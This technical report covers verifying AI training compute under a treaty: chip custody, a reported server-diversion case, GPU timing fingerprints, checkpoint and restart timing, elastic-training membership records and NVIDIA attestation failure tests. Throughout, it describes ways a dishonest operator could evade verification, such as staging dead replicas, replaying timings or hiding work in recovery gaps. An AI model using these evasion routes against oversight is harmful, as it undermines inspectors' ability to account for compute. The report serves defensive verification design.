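Suppose one of a cluster's 800 GPUs breaks and its replacement is already running. The cluster then has 801 registered chips, of which 800 attest and the broken one is under seal. The total returns to 800 only when the verifier has proof that the broken chip was destroyed. Chips in transit would need a deadline, after which a missing receipt would count against the operator. Baker and colleagues point out that states could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation. Under such a rule, the verifier could act on an overdue chip without proving that it still works.

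### What happens when custody breaks

A custody record is meant to preserve what nuclear inspectors call "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors measure nuclear material once, then rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved or changed it. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they can no longer rely on the earlier measurement and may have to measure again. A verifier can likewise recheck a working GPU at any time by sending it a new challenge, but a dead GPU can't respond, so a broken seal on its container can leave a permanent gap in the record.

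*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2026) describes an indictment over servers with restricted AI chips. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025, and the defendants allegedly had large numbers sent on to China. They allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the company claimed to store the servers, to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff. The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025. According to the indictment, two people later relabeled some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce.

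AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates the staging for that inspection to December 2025 and reports that a contractor for the server maker Super Micro pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. A second defendant, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), so the details of the staging remain the prosecutors' account.

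Attestation would have helped in such an inspection. A replica without a working GPU cannot answer a challenge, so an inspector who powered up a random sample of the servers would have noticed. But chips that an operator has declared broken are not expected to answer. A cheating operator would want to show an inspector a shelf of relabeled dead hardware, and a serial number on a sticker would not be enough to expose the deception. This is the main reason to attach a tag to each chip, or photograph it closely, while it still works.

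The case also gives a reason to trust a vendor's receipt less. According to the indictment, a board member of the manufacturer helped run the scheme while others deceived the company's compliance staff. A verifier that relies on a vendor's confirmation should therefore get it from more than one department, or inspect some of the returned chips itself. Surveillance footage from the warehouse was better evidence, since it showed the two people preparing the replicas. This suggests that continuously recording a storage area is worthwhile if the verifier controls the recordings.

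EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, from December 2026, covers five other prosecutions over similar goods and mentions relabeling and an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

### Timing fingerprints as a second identity check

A verifier might want to recognize a GPU without relying on its device key, for instance if somebody has stolen the key. The latency measurements in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* could serve this purpose. A test program records how long each of the GPU's small processors takes to reach a given region of memory. These times depend on the chip's layout, so a map of them works as a fingerprint. The verifier could store the map at installation and compare it with a new one when the GPU comes back from repair.

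The map was very stable during a six-hour test on one RTX 5090 under full load. The program took 358 snapshots. The typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, and every map had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. Six hours is much less than the life of a GPU in a training cluster, and the test did not include a repair. Memory repairs could plausibly change the map, since they change which parts of the memory the chip uses.

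The evidence that the method can tell GPUs apart is weaker. A classifier distinguished two GPUs with 100% accuracy, but they were different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 processors and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. Counting the processors would have worked as well. The paper acknowledges this and relies on earlier research for the claim that two GPUs of the same model also differ. Verifying a training cluster requires that claim to hold for very large numbers of chips of the same model. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 5 billion pairs. If each pair had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, the GPUs in about 5,000 pairs could stand in for each other.

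The same paper combines the fingerprint with a location check based on network delays, which placed a rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center. That check would reveal that a GPU had been moved abroad, but not that it had been moved to a workshop in the same city.

A dead GPU cannot run the test program, so fingerprints do not help with the chips that are hardest to identify. The operator can also refuse to run the program. The paper ranks the method below the vendor's attestation where that exists. It argues that a fingerprint would defeat an operator who forwards the challenge to a different GPU, because that GPU would produce the wrong map. This is less convincing when the operator controls the server that takes the measurements, because the timings contain no secret and an operator who had recorded them might be able to replay them after the GPU was gone.

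## Experiments with checkpoints and restarts

When a failed GPU stops a synchronous job, the healthy GPUs wait while the training software finds the fault, brings in a replacement and returns to the last checkpoint. A verifier has to decide what evidence to require from the waiting GPUs, and that decision depends on how long each stage of the restart takes.

### The stages of a restart

Many faults produce no immediate error message. When a network card dies, for example, the other GPUs keep waiting for its data, and the job hangs until a timer in the training software runs out. ByteDance built ByteRobust, described in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, to avoid this wait. Monitoring software on each machine detects an operating-system fault within about 2 seconds, a lost GPU within 10 and a crashed network card within 30. Detecting a dead switch takes 60 seconds because the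 system waits for two failed checks in a row. Without this monitoring, the operator would learn of these faults only from the timeout, which is about 10 minutes in the paper's table of detection times but about 30 minutes in its text.

The operator then has to find the faulty machine. ByteDance's engineers needed 2 to 15 minutes when there was a clear error message. One hang took them more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and one case of silent data corruption took more than eight hours of testing. ByteRobust saves time on hangs by removing more machines than necessary. It compares what the training program is doing on every machine, finds those that differ from the majority, and evicts their whole group. In a 9,600-GPU job this can mean evicting eight machines when only one or two are faulty. A verifier would see the other six or seven leave the job too, though they could still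 attest.

Finding replacements is slowest when the job gives up all its machines and asks for a new set, which took up to five minutes in tests by Salpekar and colleagues at Meta. Standby machines shorten this step considerably. ByteRobust keeps a few tested machines asleep, four for a job on 1,024 machines, which should be enough 99% of the time if machines fail independently. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the AI company Reflection instead trained on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and let the other eight run less important jobs until it needed them. Eleven percent of the GPUs were therefore official spares doing legitimate work, which gives a verifier the same problem as the small jobs on Lablup's excluded nodes.

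Next, the GPUs have to reconnect. In Meta's tests this took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The GPUs also load the checkpoint, and the first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. The whole recovery took up to 10 minutes at 98,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues could not afford to repeat such large experiments, so the times for individual stages may not be typical.

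Loading can take longer on a much smaller cluster. On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, jobs took a median of 31 minutes to load their checkpoints and training data. During loading, the storage system ran at only about a fifth of its maximum speed, largely because requests were waiting in queues. The median gap between automatic retries was 11 minutes, 10 of which were a delay the operators had set. Only 4 of 12 series of retries got training going again, and one series failed 30 times in a row.

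Finally, the job repeats the work it had done since the last checkpoint. *Leto* reports a test on 64 A100s, with standbys and checkpoints held in memory, in which initialization and loading took 35 seconds and repeating lost work took another 53. Repeating work can take far longer if the job saves rarely. In an experiment on 64 nodes, *PHOENIX* (2026) assumed a checkpoint every 5,000 steps and drew failure times at random from a rate measured at Meta. The two failures came 18 and 2,366 steps after a checkpoint. At 2.08 seconds per step, restarting from the checkpoint after the later failure would have meant repeating 82 minutes of work, in addition to 150 seconds for the restart itself. The PHOENIX software, which swaps in a new node without going back to the checkpoint, recovered in about 30 seconds both times.

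| Job | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Leto*, 64 A100s | initialization, loading and repeated work | 88 seconds |
| *PHOENIX*, 64 nodes, ordinary restart | restart without repeated work | 150 seconds |
| Beam pretraining, 6,144 GB300s | failure to first new step, median | 9.7 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 98,000 H100s | recovery without repeated work | up to 10 minutes |
| *From Detection to Recovery*, 480 B200s in use | loading only, median | 31 minutes |

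### Recovery during the Beam runs

Reflection's report covers 103 recoveries in one large training run over 21.9 days. The median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes. Detecting the failure, shutting down the job and finding machines took 5.5 minutes of that, and initialization took the other 4.2. The job took a median of 34 minutes to regain 90% of its usual speed and 50 minutes to regain 95%.

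This slow recovery weakens one of the verifier's few indirect checks, which is to infer from a job's full speed that its silent GPUs are still working. A slow warm-up could look the same from outside as a missing group of GPUs. In the Beam run, the check would have been unreliable for about an hour after each of the 103 restarts, or as much as a fifth of the run in total.

In 19 cases the job crashed again before it had regained its speed, which is about as many as expected by chance. The run averaged one failure every 4.7 hours, so if failures were independent, about 17 of the 103 would fall within 50 minutes of the previous restart.

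The report's figures on automatic recovery come from a later reinforcement-learning run on about 10,500 GPUs. Software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures (90%) without help. Of the other ten, two needed engineers to step in after automatic recovery failed, seven had their automatic recovery interrupted, and one has no record of how service returned. But only about 16% of failures in that run affected the trainer and forced the whole training job to restart. When a machine that generated the model's answers failed, the software could replace it while the trainer kept running. The 90% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well automatic recovery works when a synchronous job has to restart.

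### How often to save a checkpoint

A job that saves more often repeats less work after a failure, but in the classical method it has to stop training during each save. According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), John Young published a formula in 1974 for the interval between saves that loses the least time, and John Daly later refined it to account for recovery time.

Let C be the time needed to save a checkpoint, T the interval between checkpoints and M the mean time to failure. Saving takes up a share C/T of the job's time. A failure happens on average halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 of work. Since there is one failure in every period M, repeated work takes up a share T/(2M). The total waste is

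W(T) = C/T + T/(2M)

Recovery time adds a further cost, but it does not depend on T and so does not affect the best interval. The waste is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, which gives T = √(2CM)

At this interval, the job loses as much time to saving checkpoints as to repeating work. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) uses this equality to explain the formula.

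Kokolis and colleagues put the time to save a checkpoint on Meta's research clusters at about 5 minutes, and project a mean time to failure of 108 minutes for a job on 16,384 GPUs. The best interval between checkpoints is then √(2 × 5 × 108), or about 33 minutes. Saving and repeated work would each take about 15% of the job's time, 30% in all. They calculate that a 12,000-GPU job could spend 90% of its time productively only if saving took around 10 seconds or the cluster's failure rate fell from 6.5 to about 1 per 1,000 node-days.

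*Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) states that the formula holds only if saving and recovery are short compared with the time between failures. On 131,072 GPUs, with a projected failure every 14 minutes, the same 5-minute save gives an interval of about 12 minutes. By the formula, saving and repeated work would take 85% of the time and a 10-minute recovery another 72%, which is impossible because the total exceeds 100%. The formula fails here because it assumes at most one failure per interval and leaves out failures during saving and recovery.

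Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, derive a version for NVIDIA that includes recovery time. For the 16,384-GPU job with a 10-minute recovery, it gives an interval of about 40 minutes. They also say that if errors take very long to detect, the interval should be at least as long as the detection time. Silent data corruption is one example, since a checkpoint saved before anyone notices the error may already contain it. The job must then restart from an older checkpoint, so a verifier can't require every restart to use the latest one.

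The formula also fits best when failures arrive at a constant rate. Benoit, Perotin and colleagues (2022) point out that the best strategy is known only for this case. In their simulations with many early failures, a different strategy cut execution time by a factor of 1.9 on average. New hardware can fail often early in its life, as Microsoft's accelerators did.

A verifier should not use the formula to judge whether an operator's checkpoint interval is honest, because an operator can choose a poor interval for convenience and hardly notice the lost time. Lablup's cluster saved every 134 minutes during most of its training, three times the optimal interval of 45 minutes. It still lost only 2.2% of its time, compared with about 1.3% at the optimal interval, because failures were rare.

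Some newer systems avoid most of the trade-off. ByteRobust saves a checkpoint after every training step. Each GPU copies its share of the training state to its own machine's ordinary memory. When the network is idle, it also sends a copy to a machine in a different group, because ByteRobust sometimes evicts a whole group at once. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, the overhead stayed below 0.9%. Training paused for at most 0.04 seconds per step, compared with about 13 seconds for an ordinary blocking save on the largest clusters.

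This would let a verifier request a cryptographic hash of the training state at every step, so a crash would leave only about one step undocumented. But ByteRobust reuses the memory for later checkpoints, so most saved states soon disappear. To rerun part of the training later, a verifier would still need some permanent checkpoints.

### What a restart interrupts

Most GPUs in a restarting job are healthy. The training program has stopped, but the driver and the GPU's security processor usually keep running, and attestation needs only those two. A reset or a reboot would make a GPU unreachable for a while, but ordinary restarts don't require one on every machine. A verifier can therefore keep sending challenges to nearly all the chips throughout the recovery.

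The evidence that ties the chips to a job is more fragile. If secure hardware issues a receipt for each training step, the receipts stop during a restart. The GPUs close their connections and open new ones, often with different machines in the group. They also reload the training state from a copy that the operator controls, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't show that this is the state the job had before.

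The simplest rule would excuse the whole cluster from attestation after a failure until training resumes. Salpekar and colleagues assume that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to recover. Under those assumptions, this rule would excuse the cluster for 10 of every 18 minutes, which is 56% of the time, or 13.3 hours a day. The table below compares it with a rule that excuses only the failed eight-GPU node for the same 10 minutes. The table also includes one failure every 50 minutes, the rate calculated from Meta's 32,000-GPU log.

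| Failure interval | Share of the day in recovery | GPU-hours excused per day, whole cluster | GPU-hours excused per day, failed node only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 56% | 1,330,000 | 107 |
| 50 minutes | 20% | 480,000 | 38 |

The whole-cluster rule excuses 12,500 times as much computing as a rule that excuses only the failed node, because the cluster has 12,500 nodes. The failed node may be absent for more than 10 minutes, but any absence beyond that belongs in its custody record.

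An operator would find it hard to use every 10-minute gap for a secret job on the whole cluster, since that job would also need about 10 minutes to start. But smaller jobs start faster, and the operator could speed up its recovery without telling the verifier. If recovery took 3 minutes and the rule allowed 10, the operator would gain 7 unobserved minutes on all 100,000 GPUs 80 times a day, a daily total of more than nine hours. Any allowance based on recovery time would need regular revision as the software improves.

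A verifier that keeps challenging the healthy chips still has to find out whether they resumed the same job. To do that, it needs a way to link the training before the restart to the training after it.

### Joining the segments of a run

No published scheme for GPU clusters appears to specify how to carry evidence about a training job across a restart. The method below is inferred from what training software already saves. It splits the run into segments at each restart.

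Suppose a job saves a checkpoint at step 1,000, crashes at step 1,090 and resumes from step 1,000. When it saves, secure hardware signs a record containing the step number, a hash of the checkpoint, the list of participating chips and a hash of the previous record. After the restart, the chips hash the state they have loaded before training on it, and sign a new record containing that hash and the new list of chips. If the hash of the loaded state matches the checkpoint hash, the new segment started from the declared checkpoint. The verifier can compare the two lists to see which chips were replaced.

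This leaves the 90 steps before the crash and the recovery itself to account for. A counter on each chip could cover both if it kept its value through a reset. It would have to count the chip's operations, because the operator controls the software that defines a training step. The operator's account would be plausible if the counter had advanced by about 90 steps' worth of work when the chip rejoined, but an advance of 500 steps' worth would mean that the chip had been doing something else. If the counter returned to zero at every reset, an operator could reset the chip, run a secret job and reset it again before the chip rejoined.

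Current attestation reports do not show that a GPU computed a particular checkpoint. An operator could mix the checkpoint's hash into the nonce that the GPU signs, but that would prove only that the operator had chosen the hash by then. The secure processors that some proposals would place beside each chip seem a better place for both the hash and the counter.

Hashing a checkpoint seems to take little time. A full Beam pretraining checkpoint was 7.7 terabytes, or about 1.25 gigabytes per GPU, which a modern processor core can hash in a second or two. The hash would have to cover the weights in a fixed order, since a job may divide the same weights differently among its GPUs after a restart. It should also cover the job's position in the training data, which both Meta and Reflection save, because otherwise the operator could restore the correct weights but resume training on different data.

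A verifier cannot tell from matching hashes why a job restarted or returned to an earlier checkpoint. ByteDance's incident table covers 778,135 jobs over three months and lists 55,365 incidents. Errors in CUDA, NVIDIA's software layer for GPU programs, were the largest group at 36.1%, and hangs made up 9.9%. Another 17.3%, or 9,582 incidents, were manual restarts, in which engineers stopped a job to change its code or data. In two large training jobs, manual restarts made up 11% and 25% of incidents. A verifier that treated every restart without a hardware fault as suspicious would often investigate normal engineering work.

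Engineers also roll jobs back on purpose. At ByteDance, they sometimes change the code, return to a point several steps earlier, and check that the training loss is exactly the same. The verifier can use the same test when the operator claims that a change only made training faster, because the repeated steps should then produce the same results as before. The test doesn't work when the change was supposed to alter the training, for example by skipping bad data.

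Even a restart after a real hardware fault may bring in new software. ByteDance holds back less urgent code changes until the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, to avoid stopping the job twice. Its database records every change, so a verifier could require a signed description of the changes before the job resumes. A ban on changes would probably be too strict. Reflection intended to keep its software unchanged during the Beam run, but had to add a fix after expired credentials crashed the job. It also used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days in the middle of the run, which a verifier would have had to check separately.

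Copies of a checkpoint are harder to deal with. When a job rolls back, its engineers may discard the abandoned steps or keep the result and continue training it elsewhere as a second model. They can also start two jobs from the same checkpoint and declare only one. In either case, the signed records would show an unbroken history for the declared job. To find the undeclared job, the verifier would have to account for the chips it ran on.

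## Experiments with training on a changing set of chips

Elastic training lets a job continue on its remaining chips after a failure, so most of the cluster doesn't have to restart. This saves a lot of time, but the chips working on the job may change many times a day. A verifier needs a record of those changes to know which chips did the work.

### Meta's system for 100,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues built an elastic system, FT-HSDP (fault-tolerant hybrid-shared data parallelism), that divides the cluster into *replicas*. Each replica is a group of thousands of GPUs that together hold a complete copy of the model. In the full-scale test, about 98,000 H100s formed 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs, spread over four data-center buildings. Replicas need to exchange gradients with each other only once per training step, so when a GPU fails, its replica leaves the job and the other 11 continue.

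NCCL fixes the list of participants when a job starts, so Meta wrote its own software for the exchange between replicas. The servers' ordinary processors keep track of who takes part, while the GPUs move the data. A failure then leads to these steps:

1. The other replicas wait 60 seconds for the missing gradients before they treat the replica as failed.

2. In each surviving replica, one GPU acts as leader and asks the others whether they have finished the exchange. If all of them have, the replica updates its weights. Otherwise it repeats the step.

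3. The leaders use a shared service to agree on which replicas are healthy, and the exchange continues among those.

4. Meanwhile, the system finds a replacement for the failed hardware, rebuilds the replica and reboots all its GPUs.

5. The returning replica copies the current training state from the healthy replicas and joins the next exchange with a gradient of zero.

The zero gradient means that nobody has to wait while the replica catches up. In Meta's example, replicas 0, 1 and 2 are about to train step 100 when replica 3 returns, having last reached step 96. Replica 3 copies the weights from the end of step 99 while the others work on step 100. It has no gradient of its own to contribute, so it sends zeros:

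G = g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + 0

All four replicas start from the same weights and apply the same sum G, so they begin step 101 with the same model. This works only if copying the state takes less time than a training step, which Salpekar and colleagues say is nearly always true.

Healthy replicas sometimes send zeros too. After a failure, one replica may have finished the exchange and moved on while two others have to repeat the step. Those two then catch up the way a returning replica does. A verifier therefore can't treat a zero gradient as a sign of broken hardware or assume that every member of the job contributed to every step.

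### What Meta measured and what it calculated

In the full-scale test, the job stalled for about three minutes when Salpekar and colleagues killed a replica and for another 100 seconds when it returned, a total of 4.7 minutes. They report that the system cuts the stall from 10 minutes to 3, but the 3-minute figure assumes that two fixes made after the test, to a power-smoothing feature and a software bug, each save 45 seconds. They had not yet rerun the test to confirm those savings.

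Their calculated rise in effective training time from 44% to 80% assumes 3 minutes of stall and 7 minutes on 11 of the 12 replicas in every 18 minutes:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The paper prints 11/18 where this formula has 11/12. This is probably a misprint, since 11/18 would give 68%. With the 4.7 minutes of stall from the actual test, the result is 72%, still far better than 44%. With a failure every 50 minutes, the elastic system would reach 93%, compared with 80% for ordinary restarts. The formula also assumes that failures never overlap. If they arrive at random every 18 minutes on average, the chance of another failure during the 10 minutes a replica is away is 43%.

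The full-scale test was too short to show whether losing replicas harms the model, so Salpekar and colleagues trained models with 3 billion active parameters on 256 H100s. In the harshest setting, they removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The training loss fluctuated more than usual but eventually returned to the level of a run without failures. They extrapolate this result to models with trillions of parameters but concede that the extrapolation is open to question.

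They also recommend lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, while replicas are missing. The list of members then directly affects the training result. To rerun part of the training, a verifier would need to know which replicas contributed at each step.

### Elastic training at Google and among volunteers

Google already uses elastic training in production. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), that model's training run had several hardware interruptions an hour. Each time, the job lost tens of seconds and then continued on fewer "slices", or groups of Google's TPU chips, instead of waiting 10 minutes or more for healthy machines. The job ran at about 97% of its usual speed while a slice recovered, and the chips spent 93.4% of the whole run computing. About half of the remaining time went to rare cases in which the elastic system failed.

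*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) adds that this run used several pods of 8,960 chips in more than one data center. It also describes how Google keeps spares for its newer Ironwood chips. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each leave 16 blocks of 64 chips free to replace failed ones. These 1,024 spare chips are 11% of the total, the same share that Reflection kept spare in its racks.

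In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google divide the chips into "learners" that train separately and exchange parts of the model in the background. A central program merges updates from whichever learners send them, as long as a minimum number do, and in most of the experiments that minimum was one. The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions, at about the same speed as in a single data center.

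Their results on failures come from simulation. With 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, one fails every 26 seconds. With eight learners, 88% of the available chip time would still go to useful work, compared with 58% for an elastic system without separate learners. When the researchers trained a real 5-billion-parameter model under the simulated failures, its test scores hardly changed.

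When volunteers supply the chips, there are many owners, and the organizers have to decide whom to admit. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model for 40 days on 330 volunteer nodes, most of them with consumer GPUs. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, or one change every 45 minutes on average. A program called the Authorizer checks each newcomer's software, assigns it a part of the model and limits how fast nodes can join. In smaller experiments, training went worse when fewer than about 85% of nodes took part in averaging the weights.

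Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but the system used an average of only 16.9 updates. This was partly deliberate, since the organizers capped contributors at 20 and wanted a reserve. A validator chose the updates by testing whether they improved the model. It also compared how much each update improved the model on the participant's assigned data and on other data, which helps to expose participants who copy someone else's work. A treaty verifier could use a similar test as evidence that a replica worked on the declared job, but the verifier would need access to the model's weights.

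### A membership epoch as an attestation record

Elastic training software already records changes in membership for its own use. torchft, the fault-tolerance library for the PyTorch training framework, forms a "quorum" of healthy replicas. According to PyTorch's *Coordination (Low Level API)*, the quorum record contains a number, the participants and the time of creation. Google's system keeps a more detailed "event tape", which logs the participants in each exchange, how much data they had processed, and every failure and recovery. Douillard and colleagues can use this tape to repeat a training run with bit-for-bit identical results.

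Neither description mentions signatures, because the engineers had no reason to distrust their own software. No published system appears to produce such a record for a verifier. A suitable record for one membership epoch could contain five things:

- **The epoch number.** Numbers rise by one, so a missing record leaves a visible gap.
- **A signed member list.** The list gives each chip's device key and whether the chip is working on the job. The verifier can combine a hash of the list with a fresh random number to make the nonce for each GPU's attestation report. The signature then shows that the chip responded to a challenge tied to this list.
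- **The start and end time.** The training step numbers at both ends would help the verifier match the record to the job's checkpoints.
- **A reason for each change.** *Leto*'s distinction between failures that need a repair and failures that don't is useful here. If the operator reports that a chip needs repair, the chip's custody record should show one. If the operator reports only a software restart, the same device key should soon reappear.
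- **A hash of the previous epoch's complete record.** Any later change to an old record would then break the chain.

For example, suppose a small cluster has three replicas (A, B and C) of four nodes each, and a spare node, S1. At 10:40 node B3 fails and replica B leaves the job. Ten minutes later the replica returns with S1 in place of B3.

| | Epoch 7 | Epoch 8 | Epoch 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 09:00–10:40 | 10:40–10:50 | 10:50–12:30 |
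| Working on the job | A1–A4, B1–B4, C1–C4 | A1–A4, C1–C4 | A1–A4, B1, B2, B4, S1, C1–C4 |
| Attesting outside the job | S1 | B1, B2, B4, S1 | none |
| Not responding | none | B3 | B3 |
| Reason for the change | replica C returned after a software restart | B3 stopped responding, so replica B left | replica B returned with S1 in place of B3 |
| Previous record | hash of epoch 6 | hash of epoch 7 | hash of epoch 8 |

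The operator's software would need about a minute to notice the failure, so it would write the record for epoch 8 shortly after that epoch began. If the system reboots the whole replica, as Meta's does, B1, B2 and B4 can't respond during the reboot. The verifier could allow a few minutes for this and demand new reports immediately afterward. In Meta's design, a returning replica normally contributes a zero gradient for one step, as replica B does in the first step of epoch 9. The record should note this, because an operator could otherwise keep a replica on the list, let it send zeros for hours and use its chips for something else.

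The chain of hashes can also help reveal when a group has split into two separate quorums, which can happen without any cheating. PyTorch's *Assumptions and Recommendations* warns that two quorums can form at once if replicas connect to two different coordinators. It considers a membership change safe only if at least one replica belongs to both the old and new groups. In the example, A and C belong to all three epochs. A verifier that received two different records numbered 8, both following epoch 7, could detect the split.

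### Epochs on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs

A large cluster with 80 failures a day would have about 160 changes of membership a day, because each failure causes a departure and a return. An epoch would last 9 minutes on average, or 25 minutes at the lower estimate of 29 failures a day.

If every GPU in Meta's test cluster had to sign at each of 160 changes, the verifier would receive 15.7 million attestation reports a day, or 182 a second. If the verifier instead required new reports only from the replica that returns and accepted recent ones from the others, it would receive about 655,000 a day, plus any from routine checks of the other replicas.

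### Healthy chips idled by another chip's failure

In epoch 8, one broken node takes three healthy ones out of the job. In Meta's system, one failed GPU removes a replica of 8,192 GPUs from the job, and even if the failed GPU's whole node is unusable, the other 8,184 GPUs still work. If the verifier required attestation only from the job's current members, it would have no evidence about any of these chips until the replica returned.

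With 80 failures a day and 10 minutes per recovery, the healthy GPUs in failed replicas would spend about 109,000 GPU-hours a day outside the job. That is 4.6% of the cluster's capacity, equivalent to 4,500 GPUs running all day. The broken nodes account for only 107 GPU-hours. An operator that overstated its recovery times could gain another 109,000 GPU-hours a day for every 10 minutes it added per failure.

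The remedy is to keep challenging every registered chip, whether or not it belongs to the job, and to check its activity with an operation counter or a probe on its power supply. A replica that is really recovering should do very little arithmetic.

Smaller replicas would leave fewer healthy chips idle when one fails, but each replica must hold a complete copy of the training state. Meta chose 10 to 20 replicas as a compromise. *ElasWave* (2025) describes a system that avoids dropping whole replicas by moving layers of the model onto the surviving chips. The system trained up to 1.6 times as fast as torchft on a test cluster, but its developers call it preliminary.

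Tightly connected racks have a similar problem even without elastic training. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) studies a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs in which groups of 64 share the work on each layer of the model. One failure makes the whole group unusable for the job. The paper reports that when 0.1% of the GPUs have failed, only 94% remain available, though elsewhere it puts the loss at nearly 10%. The 6% loss is closer to what simple arithmetic gives, since 33 failed GPUs in 33 different groups would disable 2,112 GPUs, or 6.4%.

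These absences can last much longer than Meta's ten minutes. Arfeen and colleagues simulated 15 days of failures at the Llama 3 rate, assuming hardware repairs take three to five days. For 81% of that time, more than 0.1% of the GPUs were broken. They propose letting a group continue with, for example, 62 of its 64 GPUs, and offering lower-priority jobs any healthy GPUs that remain idle. A verifier would have to check those jobs too.

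### Epochs that follow changes and epochs of fixed length

Each record in the example covers one epoch, the period between two changes in the job's membership. If the operator reports the changes truthfully, the records show exactly which chips belonged to the job at each moment. The verifier's workload is irregular, because more hardware failures produce more records to check. When membership is stable, an epoch could last for hours without any new signatures, so the verifier would need to set a maximum length.

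Epochs of fixed length make the workload predictable. In *Covenant-72B*, each round had 20 minutes of computing followed by about 70 seconds of communication, which makes 68 rounds a day however often participants came and went. But a verifier who checks the list only at the start of each epoch can miss a chip that leaves and returns in between. If the epoch has length L and the chip is absent for a shorter time a, starting at a random moment, the chance of missing the absence is

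P(missed) = 1 − a/L

The chance of missing a 10-minute absence is 83% with one-hour epochs and 53% with epochs as long as *Covenant-72B*'s rounds. With epochs of 10 minutes or less, no such absence would be missed, but a day would contain at least 144 epochs, nearly as many as if a new one began whenever the set of chips changed.

Undetected absences matter less if the operator is honest. With one-hour epochs, the verifier notices one in six of the 10-minute absences. If it counts each of those as a full hour, its estimate of the total missing time is correct on average. But an operator who knows the schedule can divert chips and return them before every check, which would make the estimate too low. The verifier should therefore also send challenges at random times within each epoch.

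A mixed scheme could record departures immediately but admit returning chips only at set times. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (Keiblinger, Sieg and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason to restrict admissions. Earlier versions of its software for training over the internet let participants join at any moment, which created so many possible states that the developers could not make the system reliable. In the final version, newcomers register and then wait for a separate phase in which existing members vote to accept them.

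A returning replica of 8,192 GPUs is idle until the cluster admits it. If the cluster admitted replicas every five minutes, each would wait two and a half minutes on average. With 80 returns a day, the cluster would lose about 27,000 GPU-hours daily, or 1.2% of its capacity. Admitting replicas once a minute would reduce the loss to about 0.2%.

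## What deployed attestation services do when a check fails

When a chip fails a check or stops answering, two NVIDIA products respond in opposite ways. NVIDIA's confidential-computing software fails closed by withholding a key, so the workload cannot start. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, shows the failure on a dashboard and leaves the GPU running.

### Withholding a key

Confidential computing protects a secret, such as a model's weights, on a machine that someone else runs. The owner encrypts the weights and leaves the decryption key with a key service. When the machine starts, its processor measures the software it is about to run, and the GPU signs an attestation report. The key service releases the key only if both match approved values. A machine that fails the check still has power and a working GPU, but it can't decrypt the weights.

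NVIDIA's reference architecture lists failures that customers should provoke before relying on such a system. One version of its *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* covers clusters that use Kubernetes, software that assigns programs to machines. A second appendix with the same title covers virtual machines and requires nearly the same results. The last column below is an inference about what a treaty verifier could learn from each failure.

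| Condition | Result NVIDIA requires | What it would tell a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPU not in confidential mode | Launch, attestation or key release fails closed | The GPU works, but somebody has configured it wrongly or switched the mode off |
| Reference data or certificates expired or missing | Attestation fails before key release | The fault may lie with the vendor or the verifier |
| Key service down | Workload fails closed with an error message | Nothing about the GPU |
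| Software or launch settings changed | Machine does not receive the key | An unapproved update or tampering |
| Model's owner has disabled the key | Decryption fails during boot or startup | Nothing about the GPU |
| Administrator tries to open a debugging session | Access fails, or follows an emergency procedure that doesn't expose the model | Possible tampering, or an engineer at work |

NVIDIA also tells customers to keep the error codes and the key service's log, which would let a verifier separate these cases afterward. But none of the tests covers a GPU that stops responding. Such a GPU sends no key request, so the key service has nothing to refuse.

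The attestation and key-release checks also run only when a workload starts. If the model's owner disables a key, the next startup fails, but a program that already holds the key can keep running. Checking throughout a run would require new reports at intervals and a way to respond to a bad one. Large training jobs restart so often that they come close to this anyway. If every restart needs a key, a 100,000-GPU job that fails every 50 minutes is checked about 29 times a day.

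The same restarts make the job dependent on the key service. If the service is down for an hour and failures arrive at random, the chance that the job needs a restart during that hour is

1 − e^(−60/50) = 70%

With a failure every 18 minutes on average, the chance of at least one failure in an hour is 96%. An hour's outage of the attestation service would therefore probably stop a running job of this size, even if the check runs only at launch, because the job would have to relaunch after a failure.

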